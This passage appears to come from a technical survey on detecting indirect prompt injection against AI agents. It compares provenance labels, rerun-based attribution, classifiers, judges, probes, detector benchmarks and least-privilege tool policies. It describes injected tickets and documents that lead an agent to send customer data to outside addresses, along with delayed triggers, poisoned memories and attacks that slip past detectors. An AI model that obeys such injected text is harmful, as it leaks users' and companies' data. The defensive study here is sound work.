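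The same thing can happen across sessions if the agent has a memory. Suppose it saves a note that customer lists go to the "audit" address, and reads the note a week later through its own memory tool. A label based on the tool would mark the note as trusted. Each note should keep the lowest trust level of any text it was based on, along with the numbers of the records it came from. Wang and colleagues list tracing the origin of memories as an open problem.

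A team will sometimes want to raise a text's trust label. An order number in a ticket is untrusted text, but the shop can safely use it once ordinary code confirms that the order exists and belongs to the customer who sent the ticket. Chinaei leaves raising labels as an open problem. The code that raises the label has to run outside the model, where an injection can't influence it, and should approve particular values rather than whole sources.

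### Matching argument values

The easiest way to link a tool request to its source is to search for the request's arguments in the text the agent read, as with the "audit" address in ticket A. The software looks for each argument in the user's request and in the trusted and untrusted tool outputs, and records every match. It should first remove differences in capitals, spacing and encoding, or the search will miss text that has been trivially changed.

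The software has to know the label of the text it searches. Chinaei compared ARM with a deliberately simple baseline that looked for each argument anywhere in the session's history and treated a match as a sign that the argument was safe. The baseline missed all three test attacks. In one, the attacker's address passed because it appeared in a contact record, even though an outsider had written the address field.

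Value matching works best for long, specific values such as email addresses, account numbers, links and file names. Short values such as "10" or "yes" turn up in many texts by chance. Matching also misses whatever the model composes or rewords. In another of Chinaei's attacks, for example, the agent tries to send out the words "shadow file exists", which no tool had returned.

Even a correct match can be innocent, since support agents often reply to addresses that customers give in their tickets. Wang and colleagues distinguish text that influenced a decision from text that justifies it. A matching address suggests that the text influenced the agent, but whether the agent should have used the address depends on what the employee asked for.

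None of these papers measures value matching on its own. Sequeira and Iqbal use it as one of 17 inputs to a trained classifier. If the classifier's result is ambiguous, the system checks the action against values from earlier harmless runs. If that doesn't resolve it, a language model compares the action with the user's request. A variant of the system replaces the classifier with rules.

Their abstract reports that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. Those figures flatter the system, because they come from rules that the researchers had fitted to the same runs. When they fitted the system to a larger dataset of their own and then tested it on the benchmarks, the results were worse:

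| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |

These are false-positive rates of about 36% and 21%. Sequeira and Iqbal mainly blame the benchmarks' prompts, such as a request to read a file and pay the bill in it. Every sensitive value in such a harmless run comes from untrusted text, just as it would in an injection. On their own dataset, where users usually name at least one sensitive value, the classifier version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs.

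Their explanation is plausible, but it is bad news for the shop. An employee who asks an agent to work through a queue seldom types the customers' details, so a support agent probably resembles the benchmarks more than the easier dataset. The simulated shopping agent had the worst result. The classifier version allowed only 5 of its 11 harmless runs, though 11 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

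Rewording an attack hardly affects source-based checks, which gives them a clear advantage over keyword matching. When Sequeira and Iqbal tried three phrasings of the injections, the share of attacks blocked stayed between 90.8% and 92.3%. The checks are also fast. On their own dataset, the first two stages took less than 10 milliseconds per run, and the system needed the language model, at 1.2 seconds a call, for only 3.1% of decisions.

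### Rerunning the step without the text

A more direct test is to run the step again without the suspicious text and see whether the agent still makes the request. The agent should request the email again if the employee's instruction is enough to explain it. If the agent stops requesting the email once the text of ticket A is removed, the ticket probably caused the request.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) weakens the wording of tool outputs instead of removing them, because a legitimate request may need facts from them. When the agent proposes a tool call, a language model rewrites the outputs, turning structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports. A command to send a report, for instance, turns into a remark that, according to the text, somebody ought to send it. A stricter setting also tones down claims that an action is necessary.

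AttriGuard then reruns the agent's model with the same user request and past actions, but with the rewritten outputs. It keeps the past actions fixed because two runs that each chose their own actions could differ for harmless reasons. If the rerun produces the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it produces a call to the same tool with different arguments, a second language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks the original call in all other cases.

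The method suits attacks like ticket A. He et al. show an injection that describes sending a company's Slack messages to an outside site as part of an "audit framework". The injection contains no trigger words, and it got past PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to remove injected instructions.

In the main comparison on AgentDojo, none of four kinds of prewritten attack succeeded against AttriGuard. In a further test, attackers had full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per case. They succeeded in 4 of 61 cases (7%) when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 (10%) when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B. They succeeded in 25% to 82% of cases against the other defences in the same test.

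*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes only the passages meant to direct the agent. (Agent-Sentry is an unrelated system.) To find them, AgentSentry temporarily replaces the user's request with a question about whether the tool output contains an attempt to control the agent. The model quotes any such passages and proposes the action they call for. AgentSentry then cuts the passages and reruns the step, once with the user's real request and once with the question. None of these reruns executes a tool.

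The main score compares how often the request appears with and without the passages:

S = p(original text) − p(text without the passages)

Here p is the share of runs with the user's real request in which the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments. With one run of each version, p is either 0 or 1. If the agent asks to send the customer list when ticket A is intact, but doesn't when the passage is missing, then S = 1 − 0 = 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm if S and a similar score for the runs with the question are both above zero. It can also raise one when the scores shift over three consecutive steps, or when the agent later makes a request that an earlier check exposed. After an alarm, it continues the task with the cleaned text.

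With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo cases with any of three models. AgentSentry also intervened in 2, 4 and 5 of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model, a false-positive rate of 2% to 5%. With so few tasks, the true rate for the worst model could plausibly be as high as 12%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and got worse results than its developers, He and colleagues. On average, between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The two groups used different models, and He and colleagues excluded 62 of 944 attack cases as outside their system's scope. Each group also had more reason to tune its own system than its rival's. An independent test could resolve the disagreement. Until then, a team should expect some false alarms from rerunning and measure them on its own agent.

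Both methods make the agent considerably slower:

| System and model | Type of run | Time without defence | Time with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacked | 11.5 s | 32.4 s |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | Attacked | 14.2 s | 41.2 s |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | Attacked | 26.4 s | 50.1 s |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | Harmless | 17.1 s | 38.0 s |

AgentSentry used 2.5 times as many tokens on harmless runs. AttriGuard roughly doubled the agent's own token use on Llama, not counting tokens used by the language model that does the rewriting.

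Rerunning is weakest when the attacker supplies a false fact instead of an instruction. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks against AgentSentry's mechanisms, and 19 worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17, and the other two planted a wrong recipient as ordinary data. A version of ticket A could do the same by listing the "audit" address as the company's usual contact for customer lists. Value matching would still link the request to the ticket, because it tracks the address regardless of the wording around it, so the two methods complement each other.

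Long sessions and stored memories are another weak point. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 96 longer attacks that used delayed triggers, poisoned memories and instructions scattered over several sources, and 11 succeeded. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless workflows. Its protection weakened as the distance between the injected text and the action grew. Source labels are similarly more likely to disappear the further their text travels.

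A vague user request causes a different problem. If the employee tells the agent to deal with today's tickets, the tickets are supposed to determine what it does, so removing ticket B's text would also eliminate a legitimate request to cancel the order. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine an action, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Such cases may be a large part of a support agent's job.

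AttriGuard and AgentSentry run their checks while the user waits, because they have to stop an attack before it does damage. Investigating refused requests is less urgent, since the policy layer has already blocked the action. The team can rerun only the steps with refused requests after the session ends, and use the results as further evidence when scoring the session. None of these papers tests this arrangement. It would need the stored tool outputs, system prompt, tool descriptions, model version and settings. Each step should preferably be rerun several times, because He and colleagues saw results vary between runs even with settings chosen to prevent it.

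## Scoring whether a text reads like an instruction

A source label shows who could have written a text, but nearly every text in a support queue has the same label, so the detector also needs evidence from the text itself. A scorer gives each tool output a number, which should be high when the text tries to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

Many detectors check only whether the text contains an instruction, which is easier but too broad for what agents read. Manuals have instructions for people on which button to press, code comments include reminders for the next programmer to run the tests, and most support tickets are requests. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity", which is an instruction that the user wants the assistant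 to follow.

Jia and colleagues sort tool outputs into three classes: outputs with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, outputs with an instruction that serves it, and outputs with no instruction. Their three-class detector found conflicting instructions better than a two-class version that only separated them from everything else. They think this is because conflicting and helpful instructions can use similar wording, so a detector learns the difference more easily when its training data label them separately.

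PIShield, a detector that counts even harmless instructions against a text, can raise many false alarms. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, ran it on harmless text from several collections. It flagged 98% of the texts based on Alpaca, a set of instructions for chatbots, and none of those from Wikipedia.

Even the narrower question doesn't clearly distinguish the shop's two tickets, because the employee asked only for a summary and both tickets contain requests for more than that. A scorer needs some information about the shop to identify ticket A as the worse one. A good scorer might rate ticket A somewhat higher than ticket B, but the shop shouldn't expect much more from the text alone.

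### Classifiers, judges and probes

The scorers that need the least compute are small classifiers, which developers train on labelled attacks and harmless texts. A classifier takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1. It usually doesn't receive the user's request, so it can only use the wording to estimate whether an instruction goes beyond the task. On a laptop, Szczepaniak and colleagues measured 31 milliseconds per short document for PromptGuard2 and 43 for PIGuard, both small classifiers, which is fast enough for the shop to score every ticket.

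A larger language model can act as a judge and compare the text with the user's request. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two judges the request and one tool output, and asked for a yes or no on whether the output tries to make the assistant do things the user did not ask for. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its first word:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

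If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Liu's prompt also includes an instruction to answer "No" to ordinary requests between people. That should give ticket B a low score, but it might give ticket A one too, so the shop would have to adapt the wording.

Judges are slower. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a ready-made judge that checks both tool calls and tool outputs, takes a median of 1.2 to 5.9 seconds per check, depending on the model. It returns a confidence score, the user's goal and the action it examined, which should help an analyst. OpenAI reports that the default model caught 98.6% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate. It ran the test on 1,000 of its own synthetic conversations, half of them bad, and the published examples are easy, such as an agent that looks up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. The judge also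 flags private data unrelated to the request, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the text contains an instruction.

A judge can mistake an injection for part of the task. In an example from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a user wanted to download a dataset, and a documentation page contained an injected instruction to open ten terminals as part of the process. The judge accepted this as a normal step.

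One remedy is to ask the judge smaller questions. In *Know Thy Enemy* (2026), the model first lists every instruction in the text, then decides whether each one conflicts with the system prompt. The paper argues that a text can contain several instructions with different aims, and that a single verdict on all of them tends to be inconsistent. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) scores each sentence by how far it supports or contradicts the trusted instruction. It adds a separate score for sentences that merely look like instructions, which seems necessary for polite attacks. "Ignore all previous instructions" clearly contradicts a request for a summary, but a sentence about sending a list to an auditor may not.

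A probe is usually a simple classifier that takes as input the agent's own model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer produces while the model processes the text. The team needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. A probe adds very little delay if it can reuse the agent's own computation. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds in that case, and 139 milliseconds when PIShield had to run a separate model first.

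*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five methods that read a model's internals. It uses two open models, with 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs for each, and separates the injections that the model followed from those it did not. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

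| Method | What it reads | Qwen: followed | Qwen: not followed | Gemma: followed | Gemma: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Activations at the end of the input | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Concepts the model could put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
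| Role Confusion | Resemblance of the text to a system instruction | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Signs of an injection in the latest tool output | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens did better on injections that the model ignored, and the other three did better on injections that it followed. A method like Attention Tracker is therefore better for detecting compliance, while PIShield suits a team that wants to know about every attempt. However, AUROC averages over all thresholds and can hide poor results at a low false-positive rate. The inputs also clearly marked where the outside content began, which real agent traffic may not do.

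*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses an exposure probe to trigger a reminder in the model's reasoning. A reminder may well not be enough. Gupta and Tembey cite a test on a small Qwen model in which the probe correctly flagged 634 turns. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

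In October 2026, Liu published the broadest comparison of scorers for agents. It tests fifteen classifiers and the two judges on tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It also uses BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

The false-positive rates in the table below use each detector's default threshold of 0.5. "Tasks hit" is the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks with at least one false alarm. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts. All figures are percentages.

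| Scorer | FPR, AgentDojo | Tasks hit | FPR, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| ProtectAIv1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| ProtectAIv2, small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| TestSavant | 3.2 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
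| PromptGuard | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| PromptGuard2, 22M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| PromptGuard2, 86M | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
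| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Judge (Qwen, 7B) | – | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama, 8B) | – | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

False-positive rates on tool outputs range from zero to over 90%, and the flagged outputs are often bland. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. False-positive rates on ordinary prose don't predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAIv2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. False alarms also add up over a session, because an agent usually reads several outputs per task.

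A detector's false-positive rate on one agent benchmark predicts its rate on the other fairly well. Liu ranked the detectors by false-positive rate on each benchmark and found a Kendall's τ of 0.67 between the two rankings. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Detection rates carry over much less well between benchmarks. The same measure was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. PIGuard, which returns the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard, caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks and 2.1% of AgentDojo's. At its default threshold, it caught 73% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in that test. Horizon-Labs was the best on both agent benchmarks. The judges caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on those benchmarks, less than the best classifiers and at a higher cost.

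Small differences in the table mean little. The AgentDojo test had 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determine the 1% threshold. As a result, the Llama judge's 55.3% has a confidence interval of 27% to 75%. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which inflates every detector's results. The test included only prewritten attacks.

### Why a detector works in one place and fails in another

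Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as whole emails with and without a planted instruction. The attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were not among these inputs, but they came from the same generator and were planted in the same kinds of text.

Liu's τ-bench test used 62 attack instructions from another benchmark. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the rest. Training on the same wording therefore didn't help much, though the comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new.

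Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the relevant training sources and found no copies of any benchmark's attacks. The search could find only exact copies, so the sources may still contain paraphrases.

Other detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, and it caught 95.2% of attacks on τ-bench but only 20.1% on AgentDojo. PromptGuard2's documentation mentions no such training, yet both versions caught more than half the attacks on each agent benchmark. Liu could audit the training data of only two detectors. The form of the training inputs is probably a large part of the explanation, but a label such as "trained for agents" isn't enough reason to choose a detector.

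Other tests also found that detectors performed differently across settings. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of detector, and none was best in every setting. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a writing-style detector that scored perfectly on its developer's synthetic test but caught none of the attacks in a new set of 50 business documents. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that PIShield was the least accurate of three detectors on a mixed set of documents, but the best at stopping attacks in AgentDojo's tool outputs.

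### The attacks that nearly all of them missed

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, and Liu found that detection rates varied widely between goals. The hardest attacks to detect were instructions to perform some unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them, PromptGuard caught 39%, and no other scorer caught more than 20%. These attacks resemble the request for a poem about corn that Sewani found on a live page. They rarely lead to a denied tool request, so the other signals won't reveal them either.

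Different scorers missed different attacks. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions to change how the agent answers, but only 16% of the attacks in BIPIA's active-code group. The Qwen judge caught 61% of the active-code attacks and 1% of the instructions to change the answer. Liu asked the judges about actions and tasks and did not try other questions, so the prompt may explain some of the gap.

Polite requests like ticket A are more worrying for this detector. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested harmless-sounding instructions placed inside ordinary documents. ProtectAIv2 gave them an average score of 0.070, and the two versions of PromptGuard2 gave them 0.005 and 0.003. Coherent text around the instruction lowered ProtectAIv2's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. PromptGuard2 scored the instructions near zero whatever surrounded them. Splitting the document might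 therefore help ProtectAIv2, but PromptGuard2 would probably miss ticket A either way.

Attackers can also tell the agent to act when something happens later, for example to forward all emails when the user says "thank you". Szczepaniak and colleagues studied these "explosive prompts". At a 1% false-positive rate, PromptGuard2 caught 53% of them in documents but only 18% of the malicious tool outputs in AgentDojo.

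### Preparing the text

Some false alarms come from formatting and are easy to remove. When Liu stripped the markup from harmless GitHub README files, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. When PIGuard saw only the values in AgentDojo's outputs, without the field names, its false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and detection was almost unchanged. Cleaning should remove tags but keep comments, hidden text and any attributes that reach the model, because attackers put instructions there.

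If a detector accepts a declared input type, the engineer should use it. Sheltron accepts a tag for the kind of source. With the tag set to "other", Sheltron flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 85.6% of τ-bench's. When Liu set it to "tool_result", those rates dropped to 10.6% and 4.4%. Extra information can also raise the false-positive rate. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request, which its documentation doesn't describe as an intended use, the rate on τ-bench rose to 69.7%.

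Cleaner input doesn't rescue an unsuitable detector. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Long texts need splitting. Ten of Liu's fifteen detectors read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is a few hundred words of English. If the software simply cuts off the rest, an attacker can put the instruction at the end of a long email. The usual solution is to score overlapping pieces and keep the highest score, but every additional piece is another chance of a false alarm. If each piece has a false-positive rate of p and the pieces err independently, a text with N pieces has a rate of

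1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1%, a ticket in ten pieces has a false-positive rate of about 10%, and a document in 402 pieces has a rate of 98%. To keep the whole text at a target rate α, each piece needs a rate of

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For ten pieces and a target of 1%, that is about 0.1% per piece. The formula is only a starting point because overlapping pieces share words, so their errors are not independent. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured the effect of text length with their detector, DeFuse, which scores 15 words at a time. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless emails flagged 46% of full-length Wikipedia articles and 84% of long government reports. Sorting texts by length and setting a separate threshold for each group is safer.

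### When fine-tuning goes wrong

A team with a poor detector may want to fine-tune it by training it further on examples closer to the team's own data. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark and a detector, gives an idea of how much data this takes. At a 1% false-positive rate, its eight-billion-parameter model caught 62% of attacks after training on 1,000 examples, 90% after 5,000 and 95% after 20,000. A much smaller model caught 43% after training on the full set.

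More training can also teach a model the wrong thing. Szczepaniak and colleagues fine-tuned the larger PromptGuard2 on about 32,000 texts, half of which contained an injection. The harmless half came from emails, web pages, Wikipedia and chatbot data. They tested the model after each of three passes through the data. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The last column covers explosive prompts.

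| Stage | F1, all texts | Harmless Wikipedia texts flagged | Attacks in Wikipedia texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.240 | 0% | – |
| First pass | 0.934 | 0% | 33% |
| Second pass | 0.938 | 31% | 64% |
| Third pass | 0.941 | 47% | 76% |

The third-pass model has the best overall score, but it flags nearly half of all harmless Wikipedia texts. False alarms stayed at or below 3% on every other collection, so the problem doesn't show in the average. The model had apparently learned to flag Wikipedia text itself, even though Wikipedia supplied both harmless and attacked examples. PIGuard had a similar problem after fine-tuning, with 39% false alarms on Wikipedia. The first-pass model isn't clearly better, because it missed two-thirds of the explosive prompts in Wikipedia texts.

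The researchers also retrained PIShield's small probe without changing the underlying model. On Wikipedia texts, it caught all the attacks and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless texts. But they had trained it on texts cut at 256 tokens, and it did badly on longer tool outputs. Attacks still succeeded in 29% of AgentDojo sessions with the retrained probe, compared with 10% with the original probe and 34% with no defence.

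The shop could easily have the same problem. Its model might learn to suspect everything from the public form, or every ticket with an attachment. Mixing harmless and attacked texts from each channel helps, but it did not prevent the Wikipedia problem, so the team should also report false alarms for each channel and choose a model version by its worst results as well as its average.

### Setting the threshold and keeping the score

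Most detectors come with a threshold of 0.5, which can be too low or too high. Jacob and colleagues found that PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of harmless texts at 0.5 and caught 22.8% of attacks. Reducing false alarms to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which it caught 12.8% of attacks. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that 0.5 was too high for PromptGuard2. It caught 16.5% of explosive prompts in documents at 0.5, and 52.7% at the threshold for 1% false alarms.

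The shop can set its own threshold from ordinary traffic. Suppose it collects 5,000 tool outputs, prepares them as it will in production and scores them. For a 1% false-positive rate, it sets the threshold just below the 50th-highest score. Somebody should read the 50 highest-scoring texts before that, because a real attack among them would push the threshold up. The shop then checks the false-positive rate on outputs from a later period. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on their test data and say they should have used separate data.

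A stricter target needs more data, because at 0.1% only five of the 5,000 outputs would determine the threshold. It also lowers the detection rate. The best model from Jacob and colleagues caught 94.8% of attacks at 1% and 65.3% at 0.1%.

Some detectors give many texts almost the same score, which leaves few usable thresholds. After retraining, DeFuse scored 4.5% of harmless tool outputs at 0.9999 or higher, so no available threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the nearest stricter threshold, it flagged 0.1% of harmless outputs, and 25.8% of explosive prompts still succeeded. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 3.0% succeeded.

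The log should contain the score, the passage that received it, the detector's version and the threshold in use, because a "safe" or "unsafe" label alone discards information the shop may need later. The score is not a probability of attack, and 0.9 from one detector may mean something quite different from 0.9 from another. Akinrele and Gowda note that a detector can rank attacks above harmless texts and still leave many attacks below a strict threshold. They discuss passing uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person.

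The shop could score every ticket with a small classifier and call a judge only when the score is uncertain or the policy layer refused a request in that session. If ticket A scores 0.3, it may be well below the alert threshold but higher than most other tickets, which is useful to know once the agent has tried to email the customer list.

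## Using denied tool requests as evidence

Attackers inject instructions to make an agent do something it would not otherwise do, so those instructions often require an action that the user's task does not. For example, summarising tickets never requires emailing a stranger. If the policy layer permits only the actions needed for a summary, it will deny the email request when the agent obeys the instruction in ticket A. But if the policy layer lets the agent email anyone, the agent will send the customer list out of the company and the log will contain no denied tool request.

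### Granting tools for each task

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested how well narrow tool permissions separate attacks from ordinary work. A language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes a plan that lists the tools the task needs, limits on their arguments and sometimes their order. It does this before the agent reads any tool output, so an injection can't expand what the plan allows. Ordinary code then checks every call against the plan. In one task, a user asked who else was coming to a networking event and for their email addresses. The plan contained only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocked an email that the event's description had told the agent to send.

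Shavit applied the plans to recorded AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o agent from 2024. Without a defence, injections had succeeded in 45.7% of the attacked runs. For each kind of plan, the table shows the share of those successes it would have stopped, the share of harmless tasks in which it would have stopped at least one call, and the ratio between the two. "Free lookups" means the agent could read the user's own data, such as mail and files, without a check.

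| Plan | Successful attacks stopped | Harmless tasks affected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only, free lookups | 79% | 8.8% | 9.0 |
| Tools only | 79% | 16.2% | 4.9 |
| Tools and arguments, free lookups | 91% | 25.4% | 3.6 |
| Tools and arguments | 91% | 32.9% | 2.8 |
| Tools, arguments and order, free lookups | 96% | 31.6% | 3.0 |
| Tools, arguments and order | 96% | 40.4% | 2.4 |

The more often a rule blocks attacks relative to harmless calls, the stronger its denials are as evidence of an attack. Limits on the arguments and order of tool calls stop more attacks, but they also block much more harmless work, so their denials are weaker evidence. A team can still enforce every rule and record which one denied each call, so that the detector can give more weight to denials from some rules than from others.

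The ratios are rough, and they come from an agent that was easy to hijack. In a small live test with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of 20 injections. With a current model, attacks may cause so few denied requests that nearly all the denied requests in the shop's log are harmless.

A plan based on the user's request also can't restrict details that the request leaves out. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test Progent, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, mostly in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account.

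Yu and colleagues' own system uses fixed rules, which a language model extracts once from the company's written policy. One rule allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's history. In 183 attack cases, the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password, and the rules blocked every attempt. In 48 runs without an attack, they blocked only three calls. Two were legitimate bill payments, and the third was a refund the agent had misdirected.

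The shop can combine the two approaches, with a list of tools for each kind of task and fixed rules about recipients:

| Employee's task | Tools granted | Limits on arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise tickets | read_tickets, look_up_customer | Tickets from the dates the employee named; customers who wrote them |
| Email a summary to a colleague | The same, plus send_email | Recipient on the staff list; no attachments |
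| Answer a ticket | The same, plus send_email | Recipient's address from the customer's account; a person approves each email |

The policy layer denies everything else. In every task, it also bars sending customer data outside the company, except to the customer concerned. The employee picks the task from a menu before the agent opens a ticket, so a ticket can't change the grants.

Under this policy, ticket A's email breaks two rules, because a summary task doesn't allow send_email and no task allows the customer list to leave the company. The log should list both. Chinaei's ARM stops checking as soon as one layer of rules refuses a call, so its log could omit the reason that better indicates an injection.

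A session with no denied tool requests can still contain a successful injection. An injection that only adds a phishing link to the summary produces no tool call to block, as Sequeira and colleagues note in their Agent-Sentry paper. Other attacks use tool calls that the rules allow. In 8 of 288 attack cases, Yu and colleagues' agent was able to send the injected payment because the recipient was already in the account's history.

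### Events that logs often merge

A log entry that a tool call failed can mean several things. Mooney, in *MCP security risks*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, suggests an alert when responses with status code 401 or 500 become unusually frequent. Code 401 means that the caller lacks valid credentials, and 500 means that something went wrong on the server. Mooney notes that a hidden prompt can make an agent try a restricted resource again and again, but an expired password or a crashed database can produce the same codes. This detector needs a separate event type for each cause:

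| Event | Suggested weight |
|---|---|
| Tool not granted for the task | High if the tool sends, pays, changes or deletes; low if it only reads |
| Argument outside the allowed set | High for a recipient or account taken from untrusted text; otherwise low |
| Missing confirmation or wrong order | Very low |
| Refusal by a human reviewer | High if nobody asked for the action; otherwise low |
| Refusal by the model itself | None as a denial |
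| Error, timeout or rate limit | None |

These weights are starting points, and the team should replace them with rates from its own logs.

Shavit's results support treating actions and lookups differently. When the tools-only plan also covered lookups, it affected nearly twice as many harmless tasks and stopped no more attacks at the step that does the damage. A denied lookup still has some value as evidence, because attacks sometimes begin with a lookup. Of the first malicious calls that the full plan caught, 22% were lookups, such as an email search.

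Denied arguments are harder to weigh as evidence. In Shavit's test, limits on tool arguments stopped a further 12% of successful attacks and affected a further 17% of harmless tasks, so a stopped argument was poor evidence on its own. Yu and colleagues' rule about payment recipients did much better, probably because an attacker usually needs to change the recipient, while Shavit's limits could cover any argument, including dates and file names.

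Confirmation rules refuse some routine tool calls. Yu and colleagues applied their airline rules to recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which the agent had completed its task. The rules would have refused 5 of 6 flight bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes, mostly because the agent made a second change after the customer had said yes once. Rules about the order of calls also block harmless work. They accounted for 26 of the 35 harmless calls that the plans stopped on the tasks Shavit used for development.

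The policy layer in *LivePI* (2026) can hold a call for human approval. A held call has not yet been denied, so the log should record the hold and the reviewer's decision separately. The reviewer can choose a reason from a short list, such as "nobody asked for this" or "wrong amount". If nobody reviews the request in time, the log should record a timeout. None of the studies here measures how well a reviewer's refusal indicates an attack.

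The policy layer in *LivePI* also uses the results of other detectors. If it refuses a request to send an email because the ticket's text scored high, the refusal provides no evidence beyond that score. The log has to record which input led to each refusal, or the detector will count the same evidence twice.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

When the model declines to act on ticket A, it makes no tool request, so the policy layer has nothing to deny. The model's explanation of a failure is also unreliable.

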